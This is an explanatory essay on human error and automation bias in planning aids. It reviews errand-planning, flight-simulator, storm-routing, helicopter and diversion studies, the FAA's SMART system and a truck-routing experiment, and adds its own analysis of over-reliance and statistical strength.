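# Human error and automated analysis in operational planning

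## Human error in planning and what a tool changes

Operational planning means deciding on a course of action before carrying it out. Airlines plan flights, shipping companies plan voyages, delivery firms plan rounds, and armies and relief agencies plan operations. Someone gathers data, produces options, estimates the time and resources each would need, and chooses one. People who once did this with paper charts and tables now often begin with a map, route or estimate from a planning aid. The term covers any software that produces one of these, from an aircraft's flight computer to a chatbot.

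Organisations adopt planning aids partly to reduce human error. An aid can do arithmetic that people get wrong and apply rules they forget. But someone still has to enter the right numbers and recognise a bad answer, so mistakes may move from one part of the work to another. Finding out whether serious mistakes become rarer overall requires measuring them and knowing how people plan without an aid.

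### How people go wrong on their own

Psychologists distinguish errors of execution from errors of intention. In a slip, a person means to do the right thing but does something else, such as pressing the wrong key. In a lapse, the person forgets a step. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the intention was wrong. Planning blurs the distinction because a slip made while writing a plan becomes a mistake in the plan. For example, if a planner miscopies an address, someone who follows the route correctly will still arrive at the wrong place.

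Planning a morning of errands involves all the steps of a larger planning task. Hayes-Roth (1980), in *Estimation of Time Requirements During Planning*, used it as a laboratory exercise at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In a sample problem, the planner arrives in town by subway at 9:00 and wants to be back at the station by 11:00. The planner has a street map and a list of twelve errands, including stops at a bank, a museum, a traffic court, a pharmacy and a hardware store. Participants only wrote down which errands they would do, in what order and by which streets.

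The first step is collecting the data, where slips and lapses can cause errors such as noting the wrong house number or leaving a watch that needs repair on the kitchen table. Using a map also introduces assumptions. Hayes-Roth supplied a printed map, but most people run errands using a mental map, which may include a footbridge that closed last month.

Twelve errands can be ordered in about 479 million ways, so nobody compares them all. *A Cognitive Science Approach To Improving Planning* (Hayes-Roth, 1981) reported that planners needed disproportionately more time as the number of tasks and possible plans grew, apparently because they kept considering new alternatives when they should have narrowed the field. They coped with one or two simple time limits. With more limits, their plans got worse, and they rarely met a fixed time for an errand late in the morning.

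The best measurements concern time estimates. In a pilot study, five people each planned six such outings, and Hayes-Roth compared their plans with typical errand times from ten independent judges. The plans overran the available time by 36% on average and by as much as 90%. To rule out the possibility that the planners were simply faster than the judges, Hayes-Roth asked 20 students how long each errand would take them, then had them plan about a week later. By the students' own estimates, the plans still overran by more than 50% in three of four conditions. The plans fitted only when students had four hours for six errands, which was more time than they needed. Students planned fewer errands when time was tighter, but still too many.

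Hayes-Roth offered two explanations for why people underestimate how long errands take. People estimate an errand as a whole and leave out its parts, such as finding the counter and waiting to pay. They also want to finish the list, which pulls their estimates towards the low end of what is plausible. That wish also affects which errands they choose, since choosing means dropping some. Someone driving the same round would also have to estimate fuel, and would be tempted to underestimate it in the same ways.

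The last step is revising the plan while carrying it out. If a queue at the traffic court takes twenty minutes, for example, the planner has to notice the delay early enough to drop the museum. These experiments did not test that step because the participants only wrote plans.

### What an aid takes over and what it adds

A route planner on a phone would remove several of these errors. It adds up every leg of the journey without the bias that comes from wanting to finish the list. The user still has something to do at each step the planner takes over.

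| Step | What a planning aid can do | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Look up addresses, opening hours, weather or traffic | Enter the right place, date and units |
| Draw the map | Supply a ready map | Notice a road or hazard that the map lacks |
| Produce options | Compute and rank many routes | Set the means of travel, the limits and the meaning of "best" |
| Estimate time and fuel | Calculate from distance, speed and past trips | Judge whether the estimate suits the day |
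| Choose | Recommend one plan | Accept it, change it or reject it |
| Revise under way | Recalculate from new data | Notice changes for which the aid has no data |

Planning has always involved entering data, but a tool can turn an entry mistake into a plan that looks correct. A user who picks the Pine Street in a neighbouring town gets a flawless route to it, because the tool does not check whether that is the intended destination. Wrong settings are even easier to overlook. If the phone is set for cycling and the user is on foot, every travel time in the plan is too short, but the plan still looks orderly.

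Judging the output takes a different kind of effort from planning by hand. A person who receives a finished route sees the order of the stops but not the reasons for it, such as why the bank comes before the pharmacy, which they would know if they had worked it out themselves. They may also anchor on the route, staying too close to it even while correcting it.

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains why people are badly placed to do this judging. It discusses chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from cockpits. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong,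 so it requires more skill than average. But manual skill decays without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person cannot check each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Bainbridge therefore expected the most reliable systems, which rarely need human intervention, to require the most spending on training.

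Only some of this carries over to planning. The half-hour limit applies to watching a steady display, whereas a planner reads a finished route and often has time to redo part of it. Bainbridge granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The loss of practice carries over more directly, and recent evidence from medicine is consistent with it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Bainbridge's remark about feedback also applies to planning. People working by hand often see the effect of an error within seconds and correct it, but they make the same kinds of errors when setting up automatic equipment, where they may not get adequate feedback. A planner who mistypes a number may not find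 out until the journey is under way.

### Missed problems and wrong prompts: the flight-simulator experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared how people performed on the same simulated flight task with and without an aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the full design and scores.

Eighty undergraduates took part, one at a time. Each used a joystick continuously to keep a symbol on a moving target. At the same time, a second symbol moved slowly across a map past a series of waypoints, the positions a planned route passes through, and the student had to press the matching button at each one. The student also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid that displayed alerts for these events on the screen, along with what to press. The experimenters told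 this group that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always correct.

The eight trials, each a little over eight minutes long, contained 100 events. The aid gave a correct prompt on 88 of them. It gave no prompt on six, where students could make an error of omission, which means missing a problem because the aid did not point it out. It gave a wrong instruction on the other six, where students could make an error of commission, which means acting on an aid's wrong output, in this case against instruments they knew to be accurate. Both errors are forms of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other available evidence.

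| Events | With the aid (average) | Without the aid (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
| 6 with no prompt | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 3.92 wrong prompts followed | no prompts to follow |
| All 100 | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

Overall, the aided group got five more events in a hundred right. Skitka called the improvement modest, which is fair for the totals, but the gap was wider on the events where the aid worked, with 94% correct against 82%. Students without the aid made about 16 errors each, nearly all on the 88 ordinary events, while students with the aid made about 11, more than half of them on the 12 events where the aid had failed.

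Reports of this result have been confusing. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that the unaided students outperformed the others, which is true of the six events without a prompt but not of the overall scores. Aviation Today, a trade publication, reported the alarming percentages (41% of unprompted events missed with the aid against 3% without it, and 65% of wrong prompts followed) but not the overall scores. The 3% also slightly overstates how well the unaided group did, because any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing an unprompted event, while only the correct response counted on the 88 ordinary events.

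The study is old, and its participants were novices who took part for course credit. They were monitoring rather than planning, with one hand on a joystick, and the experimenters chose how often the aid would fail. The figures of 41% and 65% apply only to that situation. But the experiment does establish that an aid can reduce the total number of errors while causing some that people working without one almost never make.

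### Trust and reliance

The students in the aided group underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they guessed that it notified them of about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions.

People do not always use an aid's output in line with how reliable they believe the aid is. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust guides reliance, but workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the aid also affect it. A busy person may follow an aid that he or she half distrusts. Professional pilots did so in simulated flights described by Aviation Today. Virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, then stated in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

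Stated trust still has some predictive value. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between people's trust in an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations. That leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained, so a survey of whether planners trust their software is weak evidence of whether they follow its recommendations.

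Judging how well people rely on the aid also requires knowing which of its outputs were correct. Someone who accepts 95% of them may be gullible or may be exactly right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that took correctness into account. It defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In planning, over-reliance means leaving a wrong output in the final plan when the information to correct it was available, and under-reliance means making the plan worse by rejecting or changing a correct output. Twenty of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, so the literature offers more evidence about novices than about working planners.

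### A measure for comparing cases

Over-reliance and under-reliance can go into one sum. Suppose that a tool is wrong in a share *e* of plans. A share *m* of those errors survives into the final plan, because the user does not catch them. Of the outputs that were correct, users spoil a share *o*. The final error rate is then

*e·m* + (1 − *e*)·*o*

and the figure to compare it with is *h*, the error rate of people working alone on the same plans.

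Suppose, using invented figures, that people working alone get 10% of plans wrong (*h*), that 60% of the tool's errors remain in the final plans (*m*), and that users spoil 1% of its correct outputs (*o*). If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 plans contain 50 tool errors, of which 30 remain, and users spoil nine or ten of the 950 correct outputs. About 4% of the plans are then wrong, well under the 10% for people alone. If the tool is wrong 20% of the time, 120 tool errors remain and users spoil eight correct outputs, so 12.8% of the plans are wrong, which is worse than people do alone. The break-even error rate for the tool is (*h* − *o*) / (*m* − *o*), which here is 0.09 / 0.59, or about 15%.

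The same figures also show when a human check is worthwhile. At a tool error rate of 5%, users repair 20 plans and spoil nine or ten, so the check reduces errors. Below about 2.4%, they would spoil more plans than they repaired, so accepting every output unread would result in fewer errors.

The simulator experiment fits the formula if each event stands for a plan. The aid failed on 12% of events, and the students made errors on 53% of those and on 5.6% of the events where the aid prompted them correctly. That gives an overall error rate of 11.3%, compared with 16.3% for the students without an aid. Always following the aid would have given 12%, so the students' own judgement added almost nothing to it.

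Published rates of automation bias do not always correspond to *m*. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of about 7% for medical experts who judged, with AI advice, whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. That rate counts the 38 judgements that experts changed from right to wrong, out of all 560, including those where the advice was right, so it is lower than the share of wrong advice that the experts accepted. The experts switched to the AI's answer 67 times, and 29 of those switches corrected an error of their own, so switching did slightly more harm than good in that task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found automation bias rates of 9.0% in the general public and 3.9% among cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, but the experiment covered only errors of commission, so it cannot show what people overlook when an aid gives no warning.

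The value of *m* can also vary for a given tool. In an experiment with 2,784 people described by Bengio and colleagues, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If Bainbridge was right that people stop checking a machine that has worked well for a long time, *m* rises as *e* falls. In the invented example, improving the tool from 5% wrong to 3% wrong while *m* rises from 60% to 95% would leave the final error rate almost unchanged, at 3.8%. People are also slow to abandon a poor tool. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, users may keep depending on a diagnostic aid that is less than roughly 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it.

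A count of errors ignores how severe they are. Returning to the subway ten minutes late and missing the day's last train would each count as one wrong plan. Accounting for severity can reverse a comparison. In the invented case of a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, the unaided planners make 100 errors per 1,000 plans and the aided planners make about 40, of which 30 are tool errors that the planners didn't catch. If each of those 30 does more than about three times the harm of an ordinary human error, the aided planners cause more harm in total.

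## Airline pilots choosing a route around storms

Airliners rarely follow their original flight plan exactly, because storms develop, headwinds strengthen and airports close. When this happens, the crew agrees a change of route with air traffic control and the airline's dispatcher, who plans and follows flights from the ground. The crew often has to choose quickly from a very large number of possible routes, weighing safety, fuel, arrival time and passenger comfort.

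In the early 1990s, a team led from Ohio State University used this task to study how much of the planning a computer should do. NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funded the work. The fullest account is *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues. A shorter journal version followed, *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994). The participants were professionals making a kind of decision they also made at work, unlike the novice students who watched gauges in Skitka's flight simulator.

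### One planning aid in three versions

Thirty male pilots from eight major airlines took part, with an average of 9,300 commercial flight hours. Each spent about three hours on the experiment, half of it learning to use the aid, which ran on a Macintosh with two screens. One screen showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route and the weather the pilot chose to display, either current or forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed the time, fuel, altitude and turbulence for each leg of a route, and compared the totals for up to four routes. The aid already held the weather and aircraft data, so the experiment left out the typing errors that cause trouble in real flight computers.

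The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each version. Pilots in the sketching group drew their own routes by clicking waypoints one at a time, and the computer worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the most economical altitudes. Pilots in the request group could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. Pilots in the automatic group had both tools and also saw a suggested route on the map as soon as they opened each case. The computer had calculated this route to avoid all forecast turbulence and precipitation.

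Every pilot worked through the same four flights in the same order, thinking aloud while deciding what the aircraft should do. All three groups had access to the same weather data.

| Pilots out of ten who chose this route | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook: the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet: a slower southern detour | 4 | 1 | 0 |
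| Cheyenne to San Antonio: the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans: the computer's northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

### A suggestion that saved fuel

On the flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, a solid line of thunderstorms lay across the planned route. The northern and southern detours were almost equally long, but the northern one was better because it had tailwinds, while the southern one had headwinds. The southern detour was tempting because the storm cell on that side looked smaller. Four of the ten sketching pilots chose it, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. One pilot in the request group also went south, and nobody in the automatic group did.

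Three of the pilots who sketched routes never opened the wind map. One of them drew a single southern route, checked it for turbulence and chose it. Drawing a route by hand did not make him look at all the relevant data.

The pilots who did better were not always better informed. Only three of the ten in the request group looked at the winds, compared with seven in each of the other groups. Most of the request group went north because the computer's route did. The computer was searching for the shortest route, and the two detours were nearly the same length, so it was partly luck that it found the one with better winds.

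The advantage of a computed route was clearer on the flight from Portland to Northbrook, also near Chicago. Two pilots who sketched their routes wasted fuel by leaving the original route at a later waypoint than necessary. The computer easily found the earliest turning point. The aid was best at searching through many combinations, which people do badly, as Hayes-Roth's errand planners showed.

### A suggestion that led between two storms

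The flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio was harder. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000 feet. The researchers used a realistic weather pattern, based on data from the National Center for Atmospheric Research, but they chose it because they knew the computer would handle it badly.

The computer treated the forecast as certain. When it had to avoid all turbulence and precipitation, it produced an eastern route through a gap between two severe thunderstorms, very close to where the forecast placed an intense cell. The gap was clear on the forecast map, but summer storms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and these two could have grown together. If a pilot accepted light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer produced a less risky western route, which the researchers considered much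 better.

One sketching pilot, three request pilots and four automatic pilots chose the eastern route.

One pilot in the automatic group compared the computer's suggestion with the original route before looking at the weather map. He then sketched a western alternative and checked it for turbulence. The forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet on the last third of the flight, so he rejected his own route and accepted the computer's. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western one. A pilot in the request group also found moderate turbulence on a western route he had sketched, but he raised the altitude of the affected leg and kept the route.

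The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route did so without a suggestion from the computer. He picked one waypoint at a time, moving away from whichever storm was nearest, and never compared the whole route with a western one. He was also looking at the forecast while planning the first part of the flight, when he needed the current weather. The forecast showed storms south of Pueblo, Colorado, that had not formed yet, and these probably influenced his decision to go east. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

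Other sketching pilots avoided the gap but had trouble finding a good route. Two of them made six attempts each before the one they settled on. Another went east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

### Why finished routes received less scrutiny

The researchers drew their explanation from the Portland flight, where all 30 pilots went north of the storm. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it proposed. Only two of the pilots who sketched their own routes chose that one, and six flew a wider detour that stayed further from the storm.

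The difference arose at a waypoint labelled DPR, where a pilot could either turn towards the destination or continue past the storm before turning. Pilots who sketched a route built it one leg at a time, so at DPR they had to zoom in to choose the next leg. The enlarged map showed that an early turn would pass close to the forecast storm. Because they saw this while still choosing the route, they asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One talked about what to do "if the system moved further north", and looked for a route with more room.

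Pilots with a computed route did not have to choose a leg at DPR. Nearly all of them looked at the finished route on the national map, where it appeared to clear the storm, and checked the total time and fuel. Half of the automatic group never displayed the network of airways, which would have shown the other available legs.

Both routes on the Portland flight were reasonable, so the lack of scrutiny did no harm there. Layton and colleagues had predicted in general terms that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they had not expected the sketching pilots to fly wider around the storms on this flight. They acknowledged that, as designers, they had overlooked the forecast's uncertainty much as the automatic group did.

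The uncertainty mattered a great deal on the San Antonio flight. The four pilots in the automatic group who chose the eastern route over-relied on the aid, but the group's behavior does not fit the obvious explanation that they accepted its suggestion without thinking.

| Pilots out of ten who worked out more than one kind of route | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | 4 | 0 | 0 |
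| Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |

Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group considered more than one kind of route to San Antonio, more than in either of the other groups. This comparison may make them look slightly better than they were, because they began with one route on the screen and probably had to add only one more to be counted. Still, most of them looked for an alternative.

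Several pilots made mistakes when comparing the two routes. They rejected the western route because of turbulence alone, then returned to the eastern route without asking whether the storms beside it might move or grow. The suggestion acted as a default more than as an anchor, because these pilots drew a very different route and then gave it up.

Telling pilots to consider alternatives is unlikely to be enough to protect them, because the automatic group considered alternatives more than anyone else and still chose the poor route most often. Smith and colleagues were equally sceptical of the common advice to keep people "in the loop" by giving them more of the work, since one pilot had found the same poor route by himself.

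### How strong the evidence is

According to the NASA report's summary, one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. Four pilots in the automatic group flew between the storms, compared with one in the sketching group. With only ten pilots in each group, the difference could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.30. If the design made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten. Combining the request and automatic groups gives seven pilots out of 20, against one out of ten in the sketching group, and a p-value of about 0.21. If the true rates were 10% and 40%, an experiment would need more than 30 pilots in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

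The result for the Oakland flight is also less certain than it looks. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.044 from a chi-square test, but only five pilots went south, which is too few for that test to be reliable. An exact test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.09.

The Portland result is much stronger. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with access to a computed route chose it, compared with two of the ten who sketched, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand experiments. This is good evidence that a computed route changes what pilots choose, but the evidence that it leads them into dangerous choices comes from one flight and a few pilots.

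A related study makes the broader finding more credible. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) reported on the same 30 pilots and on 27 airline dispatchers who tried the three designs. It concluded that a suggestion shown early can affect how people assess the situation, as well as how they judge the alternatives.

The researchers chose the San Antonio weather to expose a weakness, so the share of pilots who accepted the bad route, four in ten, is not a failure rate for normal flying. In the earlier formula, it is a rough estimate of *m*, the share of the tool's errors that remain in the final plan. The experiment did not estimate *e*, how often the tool is wrong. No one flew the chosen routes, and a real crew heading for the gap could have changed course again as the storms developed.

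The value of such an aid depends on how often it makes bad suggestions and how much harm they do. If the small samples are representative, the automatic suggestion spared 40 pilots in 100 a slow detour on a flight like the one from Oakland, but led an extra 30 in 100 to fly between the storms on a flight like the one to San Antonio. Suppose that flying between the storms is 100 times as bad as losing eight minutes and some fuel. The aid would then do more harm than good if more than about one flight in 75 resembled the San Antonio case. If it were only ten times as bad, the threshold would be about one flight in eight or nine. These multiples are invented, but they show how an aid can improve most flights and still do more harm than good overall.

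Pilots also disagree about what counts as a good route. On the flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, going north of an isolated storm saved about 2% of the fuel and three minutes, but put the plane on the side the storm was slowly moving towards. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south for the extra safety, and three kept to the original route. All the choices were acceptable, and Smith and colleagues had no objective way to decide who was right. They concluded that pilots need to be able to draw their own routes even when the computer offers one.

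### Showing options or limits instead of one answer

The researchers suggested several ways to have the computer help search for routes while prompting pilots to examine its suggestions. The computer could present the best route on each side of a storm, so the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. A map could mark every airway with more than light turbulence. The software could also warn about a route that passed too close to a developing storm, or leave it out of the suggestions. The researchers had not tested any of these ideas, and warned that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one that the computer had not found.

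Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022) later compared some of these approaches in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*. Eight pilots navigated with three displays: a basic display (the baseline), an advisory display that suggested one path, and a constraint display that showed the range of possible paths. In abnormal situations, pilots made the best decision 6 times out of 16 with the advisory display and 14 times out of 16 with each of the other two.

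That is a large difference, although it comes from only eight people, each of whom contributed more than one decision. It suggests that a single recommendation can make decisions worse than no recommendation. Pilots with the basic display did just as well in these situations, so the difference does not show that displaying the limits helped.

The pilots still preferred the display that suggested a path, especially in the abnormal situations where it misled them, so users' enthusiasm is weak evidence that an aid improves decisions. The airline pilots in the earlier experiment also liked their software. One wished his airline's operations staff already had it and said, "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it."

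Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested another alternative with 32 professional pilots. The task was diversion, choosing another airport when a flight cannot reach its destination, for example because of a medical emergency or a technical failure. The study distinguished backward from forward reasoning. A pilot given a recommendation tends to reason backward, starting from the proposed airport and looking for reasons to accept or reject it. A pilot reasoning forward starts with the facts, works out the options, weighs their risks and benefits, and then decides, as many airlines train their pilots to do.

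Each pilot saw a map and a table of nearby airports, with the runways, the weather, the flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival. In the recommendation version, the pilot selected the type of emergency, and the software then ranked the airports and marked up to three as suitable. The continuous version highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight, so that the pilot would already know the surroundings if an emergency occurred. It made no recommendations. Zhang and colleagues also tested a combination of the two and a version with no AI.

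The researchers expected continuous support to reduce over-reliance but slow decisions down, and they expected continuous support combined with recommendations to make decisions careful and quick. Pilots with continuous support did think more about matters that the software did not cover, and they decided faster when it also gave recommendations. Their forward reasoning could still be disrupted. Unlike the helicopter pilots, these pilots accepted the version without recommendations better than the one with them, so not all pilots prefer to be told what to do.

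The timing of the help may explain part of this. In the storm experiment, the automatic group received a route before it examined the weather. Pilots with continuous support had already been following conditions at the airports when a recommendation appeared, so they had some basis for judging it.

Ranking several options can also help pilots. In *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid*, Watts, Christmann and colleagues gave airline pilots a list of possible emergency landing sites, with a dial that re-sorted the list by different criteria. The dial improved the choice of site in most test cases. Pilots took longer on average to choose, but they finished faster when the emergency was unfamiliar.

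The study could not show what happens when the software's ranking is wrong. The software's scores were fixed in advance from an expert's opinion, and the researchers judged the pilots' choices against the opinion of a single expert, apparently the same one, so the ranking in effect matched the standard for a correct choice. The storm experiment is statistically weaker, but it included a case where the computer gave bad advice.

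### An AI system for US air traffic

The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes an AI system that the agency began using in September 2026 to plan traffic across much larger areas. Before flights depart, SMART combines airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and the state of the airspace to predict where traffic will build up or conflict. The FAA and the airlines use this shared forecast to agree on routes and departure times, and the system updates its recommendations during the day. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely apart.

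The FAA announced the contract with the software's supplier in June, in *Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence* (2026). *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reported that SMART drew on roughly 200 data streams when it launched. The initial plan covered traffic at 24,000 feet and above, according to the aviation magazine FLYING. The FAA had taken the system nationwide by 11 November, according to *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (Broderick, 2026).

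SMART's users have advantages that the pilots in the experiment lacked. Much of the planning happens before departure, when there is more time to change a route and both the FAA and the airline can examine it. But a bad recommendation could affect many flights at once, whereas each pilot in the experiment chose for a single aircraft.

The FAA expects SMART to save fuel, improve punctuality and speed up recovery from bad weather. Its description of the system gives no figures for how often the forecasts or recommendations are wrong. It also does not specify whether users see how uncertain a forecast is or receive several routes to compare. Those details matter because the computer in the San Antonio case failed by treating a forecast as certain, and the pilots who accepted its route did not allow for the uncertainty either.

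Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, reported critics' objections that the $875 million programme would not solve larger problems in air traffic control. WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026) reported concerns about safety and technical errors, and the FAA's assurance that controllers keep the final say. The pilots in the storm experiment also had the final say, so that assurance alone does not show that someone will catch a poor recommendation.

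Alaska Airlines already had experience with an AI aid for its dispatchers. In NPR's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), Bret Peyton of the airline recalled that the dispatchers were sceptical at first but accepted it fairly quickly once they saw results. Savings in time and fuel, like those on the Oakland flight, appear on ordinary days. If poor suggestions are rare, dispatchers could use an aid for a long time before encountering a case like San Antonio, and by then they may be less inclined to check its routes.

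## Correcting a computer's plan for delivery trucks

In the storm experiment, pilots chose a whole route, but a dispatcher given a plan for several trucks can also keep most of it and change the parts that look wrong. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, tested how well people make these corrections. Two of the three researchers worked at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and the trucks stood in for military problems such as planning routes to gather intelligence.

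### Four aids of different quality

The 247 participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and had to pass a test of their understanding of the task. They each worked through four scenarios. Each scenario had a map of delivery destinations, a table of the revenue available in each region for each type of truck, and a proposed plan. The trucks were standard, refrigerated or equipped for hazardous materials. A long-haul truck could travel through up to three adjoining regions, and a short-haul truck through up to two. Participants had no time limit and could revise the plan to earn as much revenue as possible.

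In each scenario, a different simulated aid proposed a plan that earned 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible total. The researchers made the weaker plans look plausible, but a novice who checked carefully could find the faults.

Before starting, one group of participants received only the general instructions. The other three groups also received an explanation of how the aids worked, as a short text, a flowchart, or example tables with notes. Afterwards, all participants compared the three explanations and rated how easy they were to understand on a scale from −3 to +3. The text scored highest (1.77), followed by the tables (1.64) and the flowchart (1.21). The paper does not report whether any of the explanations led to better plans.

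Participants could tell good aids from bad ones to some extent. They trusted the perfect aid significantly more than the 40% aid, and they tended to rank the more accurate aids higher. But their final plans were significantly worse with each of the three imperfect aids than with the perfect one. As in the earlier experiments on trust and reliance, people who doubted an aid did not always correct it well.

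In the first two of the four rounds, people with more accurate aids produced better final plans. Frame and colleagues called the aid's accuracy "highly predictive" of the user's in those rounds, but it explained only 3.4% and 3.9% of the variation in users' scores. In the last two rounds, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Trust also declined after the first round, so the researchers suggested that people had come to rely less on the aid's proposals.

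### How a corrected plan can stay near its starting point

Frame and colleagues thought participants had anchored on the aid's proposals. A small invented version of the task shows how that could happen. Six regions lie side by side in order from A to F. Three trucks each carry a different type of goods, so two trucks can visit the same region without competing. The numbers are revenue in hundreds of dollars.

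| Truck | A | B | C | D | E | F | Proposed | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, up to 3 regions | 9 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 | A–B–C: 16 | D–E–F: 23 |
| Refrigerated, up to 2 regions | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 1 | B–C: 11 | C–D: 14 |
| Hazardous, up to 2 regions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 | E–F: 13 | E–F: 13 |

The proposal earns 40 of a possible 50, or 80%. It looks sensible because the standard truck visits A, the most valuable region in the table. A user checking the refrigerated truck soon finds that replacing B with D adds 3, which brings the total to 43, or 86%.

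The standard truck is harder to correct. Replacing A with D lowers its revenue from 16 to 14, and any other single replacement breaks the rule that the regions must be contiguous. A user who tries one change at a time will probably conclude that this part of the plan is already right. Gaining the other 7 in revenue requires replacing all three regions with ones at the far end of the map.

Someone starting with a blank map might compare the four possible positions for the standard truck and choose D–E–F. But they might also start with the most valuable region and choose A–B–C without the software's help. Judging whether the proposal caused the error requires knowing how often people make it unaided.

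### Whether the experiment shows anchoring

Every group in the experiment planned with an aid, so the results cannot show that an 80% aid is worse than none. The evidence does not fully support the paper's advice to improve such aids before anyone uses them.

The drop in scores below 100% may also have a simpler explanation. Someone who accepts a perfect plan unread gets full marks. A user who would earn 70% alone, plans from scratch every time, and then submits the better of the two plans would score 100%, 80%, 70% and 70% with the four aids. The score falls as the aids get worse, even though this user never anchors on the computer's plan and never scores lower than they would alone.

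If each aid appeared equally often, participants who accepted every proposal would have earned an average score of 70%. Participants actually averaged between 72.5% and 76.9% in the four scenarios, so checking the proposals added only about five points, assuming that the researchers scored people and aids on the same scale. That gain is the improvement from repairing bad plans minus any damage to good ones.

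On the same assumptions, the plans that started at 80%, 60% and 40% ended at between 67% and 75% on average, up from an average of 60%. The researchers reported no significant differences between these three groups. If all three did finish at about the same level, people given the 80% plan made it worse and people given the 40% plan made it much better. That would look more like people replacing the aid's plan with their own than like anchoring, which should leave users of the 40% aid well behind. The aid's accuracy explained only a small share of the variation, which also suggests this, because it would have explained 100% if everyone had accepted the proposals unchanged. The study could still have missed a real difference between the groups, and an average can hide a mixture of people who accepted everything and people who ignored the aid.

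Experience did not seem to help. Participants who called themselves familiar with algorithms tended to trust the aids more (a correlation of .25) and score lower (−.34). The correlations for familiarity with route planning were similar (.23 and −.23). Frame and colleagues suspected that misplaced trust was the reason. But participants rated their own familiarity, and the two ratings were so closely correlated (.74) that they hardly count as separate findings. A careless participant who picked high numbers on every scale would also appear experienced, trusting and inaccurate. The researchers acknowledged that their participants were novices and that professional dispatchers might be more motivated to do well.

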